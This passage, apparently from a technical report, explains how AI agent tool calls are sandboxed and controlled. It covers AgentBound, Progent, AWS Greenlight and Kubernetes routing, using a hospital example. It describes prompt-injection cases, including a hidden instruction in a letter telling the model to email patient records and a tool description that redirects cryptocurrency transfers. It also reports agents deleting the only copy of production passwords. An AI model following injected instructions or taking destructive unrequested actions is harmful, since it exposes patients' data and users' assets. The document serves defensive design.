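When calls share a sandbox, each call can access whatever earlier ones left behind, including files, stored passwords and running programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends controlling a sandbox's lifetime so that code, intellectual property and secrets don't build up in it. Reuse seems reasonable for the patient analysis if all forty calls serve one doctor's request and the hospital deletes the VM afterwards. The document converter should still get a new microVM for each letter.

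A system could also reset a sandbox between calls. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how long this takes for agents that try one approach to a coding problem, go back and try another. E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save a sandbox's state and 425 to restore it. CubeSandbox, another system that uses virtual machines, took 840 and 644. These times are much longer than the advertised boot times, partly because they include the wait until the agent inside can respond.

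DeltaBox took 11 milliseconds to save and 1.9 milliseconds to restore. Most of an agent's steps change very little, on average about 12% of the memory in use and 0.005% of the files, so DeltaBox records only the changes. It also saves while the agent waits for its model to respond. On a set of coding tasks, saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of the total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39% to 51% with the other systems.

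A reset has to restore files and memory together. Dong and colleagues point out that if a system rolls back only the files, running programs may still hold in memory contents that no longer exist. In the converter's case, if the hospital restored only the files after a malicious letter, a program started by that letter could keep running and read the next one.

DeltaBox restores processes and files but not the guest kernel, so an attacker who had taken over that kernel could still control it after the reset. It is better suited to a single agent exploring several solutions than to a converter that handles letters from strangers.

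### How many people use a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were running their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never done so.

The share of all developers who have used a sandbox is probably lower than the survey's figure, as Prasakis acknowledges, because a third of the respondents who used agents worked in security. But the survey may also have missed some users, since seven of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. Counting them would raise the share to 49%. Haugland reported in February 2026 that a third of Cursor requests on systems that support its sandbox ran in it. That is similar to the survey's figure, though it counts requests rather than people.

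Of the 33 current and former users, only four said that the sandbox was slow, while eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one. Better defaults would probably help them more than a faster microVM.

The other reason to use a sandbox is to avoid constant requests for approval. Cursor's sandbox reduced how often agents stop by 40%, and *How we contain Claude across products* reports 84% fewer permission prompts after Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. The two companies counted different things, so these figures don't show which sandbox is better. Anthropic also found that users approved about 93% of prompts. A prompt that people nearly always accept provides little protection, so replacing it with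 a fixed limit can improve both safety and convenience.

A sandbox can also confuse the agent. Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands until the company changed the error messages to show which limit had caused the failure. Sandboxes can break ordinary programs too. A user's report on Cursor's forum, *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, describes every sandboxed command failing without any message after a new version of macOS came out. The standard shell had begun requesting hardware details that the sandbox's rules didn't allow.

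Virtual machines cause other difficulties. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in a virtual machine on the user's computer, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

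### SideKernel

Prasakis used the survey to design SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on Macs. Typing `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a temporary microVM with that folder attached and Claude Code installed. SideKernel copies in the developer's Claude settings and makes any network port opened in the microVM available on the Mac. The agent can request a file from elsewhere, and the developer gives approval outside the sandbox. A `save` command keeps installed packages for later sessions, and a proxy on the Mac adds the Claude login to requests so the microVM doesn't hold it.

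Some of this convenience weakens security. The agent can read or destroy anything in the attached folder, and it can open a port on the Mac that leads to a malicious service. It has internet access unless the developer turns it off, and the developer can't restrict that access to chosen sites. Reusing saved packages between sessions also carries the usual risk.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs in 23 tests of convenience, such as whether installed packages survive a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, so its high score is unsurprising. The tests didn't measure security, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's code.

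### Kudelski Security's four tools

In November 2026, Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, compared nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell for the security company Kudelski Security. A developer choosing among these four is also choosing between kinds of isolation:

- **nono** uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, so it belongs with the restricted processes. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), a recent feature gives each tool call its own files, network destinations and stand-in credential, and withdraws them when the call ends.
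- **Docker Sandboxes** runs each agent in a microVM. It is free but closed-source. It was the only product in Prasakis's tests that listed the sites an agent had contacted, and the only one with a store for the user's own passwords and keys.
- **Microsandbox** is an open-source microVM system. Prasakis found that it mainly serves developers who start sandboxes from their own programs, which may explain its lower score for interactive use.
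- **OpenShell** runs each agent in a container, with the kind of network rules that Red Hat tested.

The hospital's converter opens files from strangers, so either microVM product would be a better starting point than nono or OpenShell alone, provided the hospital also limits network access. For the date calculator, nono would be enough and would probably start faster.

There is little independent evidence of how well such products resist attack. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a September 2026 test of nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two of TNG's own products against six kinds of attack. None of the four blocked every attack, though TNG judged each better than no sandbox.

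## Who decides what a tool may do, and how is it written down?

A sandbox enforces whatever rules it gets, including careless ones. Four parties could write the rules for the hospital's document converter, tool C, and each knows something the others don't.

| Who decides | What they know | Likely mistake |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The tool's developer | What the code needs in order to run | Asks for too much, because a missing permission causes complaints and an extra one doesn't |
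| The organisation | Which data is sensitive, and what laws and contracts require | Writes one rule for every task, which is too loose for most of them |
| The user | What they want done right now | Approves without reading |
| A language model that drafts rules for the task | The request and the list of tools | Misreads the request, or obeys an attacker's text |

### Forbidden commands or permitted resources

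A list of forbidden commands is easy to start with, because a tool keeps working until somebody adds a line that affects it. But an attacker needs only one harmful command that the list's author didn't foresee, and there are usually several ways to get the same effect, as Zed showed with the rule against `git`. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, which found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

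Omissions are easier to notice in a list of permissions than in a list of prohibitions. If the hospital forgets to list a folder that the converter needs, the converter fails and someone complains. A missing prohibition has no visible effect until someone exploits it. A list of permissions can also name files and servers instead of commands, so the kernel or the egress proxy can check each access, whatever command led to it.

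A permitted list can still allow too much, for example if one entry covers the user's whole home folder. It also helps to add prohibitions for the few things the hospital never wants a tool to do, such as sending patient records to a private email address.

### AgentBound's manifests

Android apps declare the permissions they need in a manifest. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) adapted this system to MCP servers in *AgentBound*. They collected 16 uses of agents from the research literature and matched them to Android permissions, then removed permissions that make sense only on a phone and added some that desktop programs need, such as reading environment variables. The resulting permissions cover files, the system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few others, such as the clipboard.

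In that vocabulary, a manifest for tool C could look like this (the field names are simplified):

```json
{
  "description": "Turns one letter or scan into plain text.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read",
    "mcp.ac.network.client"
  ],
  "fixed_permissions": {
    "hosts": ["packs.example.com"],
    "variables": ["PACKS_LICENCE"]
  }
}
```

The capabilities are general, and the first one means only that the converter reads some files. When the harness starts the converter, it has to turn each capability into a runtime permission for a particular folder, server or variable, and the user has to approve it. If the harness asks for anything outside the manifest, such as write access here, AgentBound stops the run. The developer can set in advance the values that never change, such as the language-pack server. But the letter is different every time,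 so under AgentBound's design the user would have to approve each one. The hospital would do better to have the harness fill in the path of the letter the doctor chose.

AgentBound runs each server in its own Docker container, with no changes to the server's code. The container contains only the permitted folders and variables. AgentBound first installs the server's package, then looks up the addresses of the permitted hosts and sets a firewall to block all others. As with other address-based rules, this may let the server reach other sites that share a permitted address. Package installers can run code, so a malicious package could presumably use the network before the firewall rules apply. The container adds roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to start-up and less than a millisecond to a typical operation.

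### How accurate are the manifests?

Few developers have written manifests for their MCP servers, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to derive them from each server's source code and documentation. GPT-5 mini read this material five times, each time listing the capabilities the server needed and the reason for each. GPT-5 then merged the five drafts. Ordinary software rejected anything outside the vocabulary.

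The manifests for 296 popular servers listed outgoing network access for 83% of them, reading environment variables for 80%, reading files for 74% and writing files for 49%. A program that steals keys needs much the same capabilities, because it has to read the keys and send them out. The general list of capabilities therefore can't separate good servers from bad ones, and most of the protection has to come from the runtime permissions.

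The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from only 21 manifests, of which developers accepted 17 and rejected four. The researchers had sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, but 71 never replied and four were still discussing theirs. One developer objected that the server never read local files. Another wanted the server to have access only to the variables it used, which the runtime permissions would provide.

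In a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the model agreed with them on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96.5%. This rate makes the model look better than it is, because many of the decisions are easy, such as whether a server needs a camera. The model's whole manifest matched the human one for 28 of the 48 servers, or 58%. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the model had left out. An omission breaks the tool until someone corrects it, which is safer than granting too much. The model's manifests are good first drafts, but somebody who knows the tool should still review them.

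### Which attacks AgentBound stopped

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tries to steal the user's private login key. Without a sandbox, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but not send it. Adding file limits stopped it from reading the key too.

They then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped eight. A ninth combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop it only when it tried to reach a forbidden resource. One of the eight was a mapping server that quietly replaced Google's address with an attacker's. The manifest for that test came from the original, harmless version of the server. If the model had derived the manifest from the altered code, it might have listed the attacker's address as one the server legitimately needed.

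Five of the attacks got through. In one, the description of a server that tells the time included instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool to an address the attacker chose. The transfer tool stayed within its permissions because it contacted only the service it was supposed to contact. To catch this attack, a rule would have to check the recipient of the transfer as well as the service the tool contacts.

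### Asking the user each time

The doctor could check the recipient if the assistant asked before every call. But at forty tool calls per question, as in the earlier example, ten questions a day would produce 400 prompts. At five seconds each, the doctor would spend more than half an hour answering them.

People respond by clicking "allow" without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of prompts, which fits this pattern, though many of those requests were probably harmless. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly stopping to approve its work. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that companies complain there is little point in automating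 work if agents are always waiting for people.

Approval works better for rare decisions where the user knows something that the rules can't include. For example, the doctor knows whether the letter's sender should get a reply, but has no special knowledge of whether the converter should read an environment variable.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks the arguments of each call and consults the user only when an agent needs more access. A rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions. In simplified form, two rules for the hospital might be:

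```
allow convert_document when file == "letter-17.pdf"
allow analyse_records when patient == 4471
```

Conditions can also compare numbers, match text patterns or require a value from a list. When the model requests a call, Progent checks the prohibitions for that tool first and then the permissions, and refuses the call if nothing matches. Ordinary code makes this decision, so an injected instruction can't override it. By default, the agent gets an error message explaining the refusal and can try another way to finish the task. A rule can instead end the run or ask the user.

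Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to compare letter 17 with the patient's records, without giving a patient number. The first policy lets the assistant convert that letter and analyze any patient's records. The converted letter names patient 4471, and the model proposes limiting the analysis to that patient. The letter also contains a hidden instruction to email the records to an outside address. If the model follows this instruction, it may propose a new rule that allows the email.

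Progent treats these two proposals differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that *P′* allows and *P* refuses. For the limit to patient 4471 there is no such call, so the change takes effect. For the email rule there is one, so the change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, however badly the attacker misleads the model.

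A change can satisfy this guarantee and still be wrong. The letter could cause the model to limit the analysis to patient 9020 instead, and Progent would apply that change without requiring approval, because the first policy allowed every patient. The doctor can avoid this by putting the patient's number in the original request.

The hospital can also set permanent rules that rank above those for a task, and the tool's developer and the user can add their own layers. If a higher layer forbids a call, no lower layer can allow it. An explicit permission in a higher layer is also final, so a task's rules can't narrow it. The hospital should therefore use its own layer mainly for prohibitions.

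Progent suits tools with simple arguments, such as a patient number or a recipient. It is much weaker for the Python interpreter, whose argument is a whole program. A text pattern for recognising dangerous programs is another list of forbidden commands, so the interpreter still needs a sandbox that limits what the program can reach.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while exposed to injected text meant to divert it. The injections succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

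In these tests, Progent accepted every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. In other settings on AgentDojo, keeping the first policy unchanged cut successful attacks to 2.5%. Allowing changes but refusing all wider permissions did better than accepting them. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it, no attack succeeded, though the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of the changes would have widened permissions, so such a reviewer would see far fewer prompts than one who approves every call.

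Attack success stayed below 5% with every model that Shi and colleagues used to write the rules. Hand-written rules did better on ASB, where they stopped every attack. Most of the model-written rules' failures on ASB involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. The researchers doubt that a person could tell such tools apart without knowing beforehand which to trust.

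### What model-written rules cost

Another test suggests that the simplest part of such rules accounts for most of their effect. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, had GPT-5.2 write a plan for each AgentDojo task from the user's request and the list of tools, before it could read anything an attacker had written. Shavit then replayed old recordings of a GPT-4o agent and checked which calls the plan would have flagged.

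| What the plan restricts | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks with a flagged call |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
| Which tools the agent may use | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and their arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and the order of steps | 3.3% | 40.4% |

At least 15% of the harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. The replay probably exaggerates both the security and the harm to usefulness, because a live agent could respond to a refusal by finding another way, as Progent's agents did.

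The two papers report different results for a simpler defence, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. Shi and colleagues found that it let more attacks through than Progent and made the agent less useful. Shavit rescored published runs of the same defence and found that 6.5% of attacks succeeded, with no loss of usefulness. The two evaluations used different versions of GPT-4o, which may explain part of the gap. The case for a list of permitted tools is therefore strong, but the added benefit of detailed rules on tool arguments is less clear.

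Shavit restored some of the lost usefulness by exempting tools that only read the user's own data, since most attacks cause harm when the agent writes or sends something. Combined with limits on tools and arguments, the exemption reduced the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%, and 4.3% of attacks still reached their harmful step. The hospital shouldn't use this exemption for patient records, because reading a record already passes it to the model, which another company may host.

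A second model can also review flagged calls in place of a person. Shavit's reviewer never saw the tools' output, so injected documents couldn't reach it directly. With the exemption in place, it cleared about a quarter of the flagged harmless calls and none of the harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. Nobody tried to trick the reviewer, but an attacker could try to do so by hiding a message in a call's arguments.

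All these figures come from older agents. In Shavit's small pilot with GPT-5.2 as the agent and no defence, none of 20 injections worked. The rules are still necessary, because the 464 attackers in the contest found weaknesses in every model tested, but current agents have less to gain from them than a drop from 45.7% suggests.

### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

One objection to all such rules is that a permitted action can still be a mistake. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the agents that deleted the only copy of the production passwords had permission to change the folder it was in. The study covered 500 harmless scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the prompt no longer stated what the user had authorised, the rate of unrequested actions rose by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

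Qu and colleagues conclude that when the prompt states the limits, the agent matches its actions to that text instead of working out the limits for itself. A test that always states the limits would therefore make agents look more careful than they are. The finding also means that stating the limits clearly is an easy precaution, although Lim and Neo found a model that ignored such a statement.

Rashidi thinks access control has missed this problem because a rule can specify whether a type of action is permitted, but not whether the user wants a particular action now. None of the access-control papers in his survey addresses the problem.

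Narrower permissions solve part of the problem. An agent that tidies a folder may need to move files but not delete them. AgentBound has separate permissions for writing and deleting, but its containers make a folder either read-only or writable, so they can't enforce the difference. Landlock can enforce it, though an agent with write access could still destroy a file by emptying it. Permissions can also expire, as in PORTICO, a system Rashidi describes that withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the step that needed it.

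For the rest, the hospital can hold file changes for a single review at the end, as Sandlock allows, and require advance approval only for messages and payments, which are hard to undo.

### Valid credentials at a remote service

The other objection is that a local sandbox can't control what another company's machines do. Suppose the assistant logs in to an outside appointment system with a receptionist's credentials, and an injected instruction makes it cancel all of Tuesday's appointments. The sandbox allows the connection because the server is permitted, and the appointment system carries out the request because the login is valid.

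A Progent-style rule could check the request before it is sent, for example by allowing the assistant to change only one patient's appointment. But the hospital also needs the service to enforce limits, because any other program that obtains the credentials can bypass Progent.

The simplest such limit is to give the agent its own account with fewer rights. Inside IT, a Swiss news site, reports that AWS's new "IAM for Agents" gives agents an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, so they no longer have to use an employee's permissions. Someone still has to work out which permissions the account needs. S&P Global (2026) describes an AWS tool, Policy Autopilot, that drafts these permissions from an application's code, much as AgentBound drafts manifests.

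These replies work only if the service offers narrow permissions and actually enforces them. If the appointment system has only one level of access, the hospital can restrict only the requests it sends.

### AWS Greenlight

AWS announced a preview of Greenlight on 1 December 2026. The service uses a language model to draft an organisation's rules for its agents and mathematical logic to check them. AWS already had a feature that accepted rules in plain language, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

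Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts the rules and the customer approves them. Greenlight denies all tools and network destinations at first, and the customer chooses which to allow. The model drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then looks for rules that conflict and for ways an agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a rule, the customer can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight sends the approved rules to a gateway or sandbox that runs outside the agent's harness and checks every call. Greenlight can later propose changes based on the agent's activity, which the customer must also approve.

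Millward (2026) says in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the search for unintended access covers combinations of permissions. This probably makes the search the most valuable part. Suppose one rule lets the patient analysis write to a shared folder, another lets the converter read that folder, and a third lets the converter contact its maker. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they let the converter send patient records to its maker. A person who reviews the rules one at a time could easily miss this.

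AWS argues for proof over testing on the grounds that small error rates add up. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.) Greenlight blocks the errors that break a rule, but it doesn't make the agent's steps more accurate, and an agent can still do the wrong thing within the rules.

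Garman also says the logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation. That is fair once a rule is in mathematical form, but a language model first has to turn the customer's words into that form. In an example from Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, an airline's rule is never to leave a passenger stranded. Software can't check that until somebody decides what "stranded" means in terms of tool calls, perhaps that the agent may not cancel a booking before it has confirmed another. If the model chooses the wrong definition, Greenlight will prove that the agent obeys the wrong rule. AWS acknowledges part of this. According to Computertrends, the company says that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has described, and that customers are responsible for choosing the right rules.

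The hospital would have the same difficulty with an instruction like "never send identifiable patient data to outsiders". A tool call shows the destination but not whether a paragraph of text identifies someone. A stricter rule that software can check would be safer, such as allowing tool D's output to go only to the hospital's own server, though it would also block some harmless messages.

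## How does a policy send each task to the right environment?

Permissions determine which files and servers the document converter may use, but not whether it runs as a restricted process or in a confidential container. The right environment depends on the data as well as the tool. Because the data changes from call to call, the harness needs a rule it can apply to every call, rather than a choice the hospital makes once for each tool.

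### The routing rule

A task has five needs:

- an isolation level, which is the weakest barrier the hospital will accept around the tool (1 for a restricted process or a container, 2 for gVisor, 3 for a virtual machine)
- secrecy from the host, if the host must not be able to read the data
- the places where the task may run
- the connections it has to make, with all others blocked
- any special hardware, such as a GPU

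Isolation and secrecy are separate needs. A microVM and a confidential VM isolate the tool similarly, but only the confidential VM hides its memory from the host.

The rule discards every environment that misses any need, takes the cheapest one left, and refuses the task if there are none:

```
choose(task, environments):
    suitable = empty list
    for each env in environments:
        if env.isolation >= task.isolation
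           and (env.hidden_from_host or not task.hidden_from_host)
           and env.place is in task.places
           and env can allow task.connections and block all others
           and env has task.hardware:
               add env to suitable
    if suitable is empty:
        refuse the task
    return the cheapest env in suitable
```

The harness compares prices only among environments that meet all of a task's requirements. If it instead gave each environment a score that combined security and price, a low enough price could outweigh missing encryption, and patient records could end up in an ordinary microVM.

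The tool's manifest can list the connections and hardware it needs. Choosing the isolation level takes more judgement, because it depends on who wrote the code and what input it will process. AWS's *Agent Sandbox on EKS*, a guide to running agents on Amazon's Kubernetes service, helps by listing which threats each runtime does and doesn't stop, though it is too optimistic about how well microVMs protect against side channels.

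A task's needs can conflict. The coding-agent sandbox in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) normally uses a virtual machine, but switches to a container when the user and the agent both need the GPU, because passing the card through to a virtual machine would be too much trouble. The paper acknowledges that the container is the weaker boundary. The switch is reasonable on a developer's own machine, but the hospital's rule would not allow it for the converter. If the converter needed both a virtual machine and a GPU, the hospital would have to provide a virtual machine with GPU access or do without the GPU.

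### Routing the hospital's four tools

Suppose the hospital has six environments. The costs are invented units per call, and each environment can restrict connections through an egress proxy.

| Environment | Isolation level | Hidden from host | Place | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Restricted process | 1 | No | Frankfurt | 1 |
| gVisor | 2 | No | Frankfurt | 5 |
| MicroVM | 3 | No | Frankfurt | 4 |
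| MicroVM | 3 | No | Virginia | 3 |
| Confidential container | 3 | Yes | Frankfurt | 40 |
| Confidential container | 3 | Yes | Virginia | 30 |

None of the four tools needs special hardware, apart from the processor feature that secrecy requires. The rule then gives these results:

| Tool | Isolation level | Hidden from host | Places | Connections | Choice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A, date calculator | 1 | No | Any | None | Restricted process |
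| B, Python interpreter | 2 | No | Any | None | MicroVM in Virginia |
| C, document converter | 3 | No | EU | Downloads from `packs.example.com` | MicroVM in Frankfurt |
| D, patient analysis | 3 | Yes | EU | The hospital's own server | Confidential container in Frankfurt |

The required isolation level is a minimum, so a stronger environment is always acceptable. The interpreter needs only level 2, but it gets a microVM because the microVM is cheaper than gVisor here. It can run in Virginia as long as it handles only public data. For the patient analysis, the confidential container in Virginia would be cheaper and would hide the records equally well, but it does not meet the task's location requirement.

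The converter's row depends on the hospital's questionable decision to let the provider read referral letters but not records, even though letters also contain patient data. If the hospital barred the provider from reading letters too, the converter would need a confidential container every time.

### When data from different sources meet

A task often uses several inputs, each with its own label. Let *i* be the isolation level an input requires, *h* be 1 if the host must not read it and 0 otherwise, and *P* be the set of places where it may go. A task that uses inputs 1 and 2 then needs

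*i* = max(*i*₁, *i*₂)

*h* = max(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*P* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂

As with the places, the data may reach only the destinations that every input allows. Hardware needs add up across inputs.

The policy takes the strictest value each time because every label protects somebody, and the task's result may reveal something about any of its inputs. The combined requirements can be stricter than those of any single input. For example, a letter from a stranger may be malicious and so need a virtual machine, but it doesn't need to be hidden from the host. Blood results from the hospital's own database may need to be hidden from the host, but with only light isolation. A task that reads both needs a virtual machine that is also hidden from the host.

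The set of allowed places can also be empty. If a Swiss hospital shares data that must stay in Switzerland, no environment can combine it with records that must stay in the EU. The rule blocks the task, and the two hospitals have to change their agreement or exchange only data that neither needs to restrict.

Suppose the patient analysis produces its report as a scanned chart, and the doctor asks for plain text. The model calls the converter, which normally runs in a microVM. But the chart keeps the label of the patient records used to make it, so this call must run in the EU and keep the data hidden from the host. Only the confidential container in Frankfurt meets both requirements. If the hospital has no such container for the converter, the harness must refuse the call.

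The label also restricts connections, so the data can reach only the hospital's own server. The converter normally downloads language packs from its maker, so the hospital has to install them in advance and block that download. Otherwise the converter could send the chart to its maker, even from an encrypted machine.

The converter's text inherits the same label, so the model that reads it must also run in an environment suitable for that label. After that, anything the model writes may contain patient data. If the doctor asks how long the patient was in hospital, the model passes the admission and discharge dates to the date calculator. If the calculator runs as an ordinary restricted process, its host could read those dates, so strictly the calculator needs a confidential container too.

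Labels therefore tend to get stricter as a conversation goes on, and more calls need the most expensive environment. The hospital could keep one confidential container ready for small trusted tools such as the calculator, and start a new conversation for each patient. It could also let a reviewed program lower a label, for example after reducing a thousand records to one average, but the model itself should never be able to lower one.

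### Building the rule in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has no built-in version of the routing rule, but it can carry out the rule's decision, mainly through RuntimeClass, a named setting that selects the container runtime for a pod. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime Class*, an administrator installs a runtime such as gVisor or Kata on some machines, gives it a class name, and can list the labels a machine must have to run it. Kubernetes combines these labels with any that the pod requires and rejects the pod if the two sets conflict.

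The class can also record how much extra memory the runtime uses, so that the scheduler leaves room for it.

Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes extension for agents, builds on this. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* explains that it manages sandboxes but leaves the isolation to the runtime. It works with three kinds of object:

- A template describes a sandbox, including its runtime class, machine labels, container image and network rules.
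- A warm pool keeps several sandboxes from one template ready for use.
- A claim requests one sandbox from a named pool.

In Kubernetes' *Warm Pool Quickstart*, the administrator owns the template and the user submits the claim. This division suits the hospital because the harness can choose between approved environments but can't create a weaker one. According to Kubernetes' *Runtime API*, a template also rejects by default any claim that adds environment variables or storage.

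Red Hat (2026) says an administrator can move a template to Kata by changing one field, and users keep the same interface. Google's announcement of the project, *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025), says developers can pick the runtime that suits their balance of security and speed. For patient data, leaving the choice to an administrator is safer, because a developer under pressure has a reason to favor speed.

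A simplified template for converting protected documents might look like this. It leaves out resource limits and the rule that lets the harness's requests in.

```yaml
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxTemplate
metadata:
  name: convert-confidential-eu
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: confidential
      nodeSelector:
        topology.kubernetes.io/region: eu-central-1
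      containers:
      - name: converter
        image: registry.hospital.example/converter-with-packs
  networkPolicy:
    egress:
    - to:
      - ipBlock:
          cidr: 203.0.113.10/32   # the hospital's own server
```

If the hospital leaves network rules out of a template because it thinks it doesn't need any, Agent Sandbox applies a default that blocks internal addresses but allows access to the whole public internet. The converter could then upload the chart to any public internet address.

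### Admission rules

An admission rule is a check that Kubernetes' central server, the API server, makes before accepting a new object. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* is a ready-made set of these rules for Agent Sandbox. It rejects any sandbox that doesn't use gVisor or that is set to use the host's network or folders, run with administrator rights or receive a Kubernetes login token. It checks every container in the pod, including the short-lived ones that run at start-up, so nobody can hide a privileged container behind a harmless one. The project's tests submit one acceptable sandbox and 17 faulty ones, and the API server accepts only the first.

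This policy sets the same minimum for every sandbox, and because it requires gVisor by name, it would reject a Kata sandbox. The hospital needs a rule that depends on the data. The harness could label the claim "patient records", for example, and an admission rule could then accept a claim with that label only if it names a confidential pool in the EU.

The API server enforces such rules, so they hold even if an agent bypasses the harness. Podala Narasimha (2026) makes this argument in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* for agents that manage Kubernetes itself. One of the paper's rules stops any agent account from deleting a workload or reducing it to zero copies. The rule still applies if an attacker steals the agent's token and contacts the API server directly.

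### One request from start to finish

With these parts in place, converting the chart would go like this:

1. The patient analysis returns the chart, and the harness stores it with the label of the records. The model asks to convert it.
2. The harness combines that label with the converter's own needs and runs the routing rule, which selects the confidential container in Frankfurt.
3. The harness submits a claim that names the pool `convert-confidential-eu` and carries the label "patient records". The API server checks that this label and this pool may go together.
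4. The Agent Sandbox controller gives the claim a sandbox that is already running. When the controller first created that sandbox, the API server checked its settings, the scheduler found a machine with the German label, and the machine's runtime booted the confidential VM.
5. The harness sends the encrypted chart to the sandbox. The sandbox proves to the hospital's key broker what software it is running, and gets the key.
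6. The converter returns the text, encrypted, and the harness stores it with the same label. The harness then deletes the claim, which deletes the sandbox. The pool has already started a replacement.

Kubernetes' *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, a worked example for Microsoft's cloud, uses much the same process with an ordinary Kata virtual machine for each user. A claim is ready in a couple of seconds because the pool boots the virtual machine in advance. The example's network rules are too loose for the hospital, though. They allow connections to port 443 at any address, so the converter could send a letter to any website that uses HTTPS.

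The Kubernetes settings route the task to the right environment, but they can't keep the patient records secret from the cloud provider, which often operates the control plane where the checks run. A dishonest provider could ignore the runtime class and start the pod as an ordinary container. Only the key broker at step 5 would then protect the records, because an ordinary container can't produce the attestation evidence that the broker requires.

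### Checking a remote tool's clearance

If the converter were a remote service, the hospital could only decide whether to send the data, not which environment the converter runs in. The Model Context Protocol has no standard way to make this decision, because a server just lists its tools and most harnesses offer all of them to the model.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes an extension that is part of Enclawed, an agent gateway made by Metere's company. Under this extension, a tool server publishes a short signed document, its "clearance", which states how sensitive the data it handles may be. In the healthcare version, the levels run from public and internal data to protected health information (PHI), sensitive PHI and embargoed research.

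Before any tool call, the harness downloads the document and goes through these checks, stopping at the first failure:

1. The document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
2. The signing key belongs to a signer the hospital already trusts, it hasn't expired, and the hospital lets that signer vouch for the stated level.
3. The signature matches the document's contents.
4. The stated level is at least as high as the data requires.
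5. If the document lists host names, the server's is among them.

A server can't raise its own level, because the level is part of the signed text and each signer has a limit on what it may vouch for. If the converter's maker were cleared only for internal data, check 4 would fail when the harness tried to send the converter the chart, which needs clearance for PHI.

Passing these checks admits the server, but its tools need separate permission. The hospital keeps a list of permitted tools for each server, and the harness refuses calls to any other tool before contacting the network, even if the server advertises it. The harness repeats the clearance check on every call and records each decision in a tamper-evident log.

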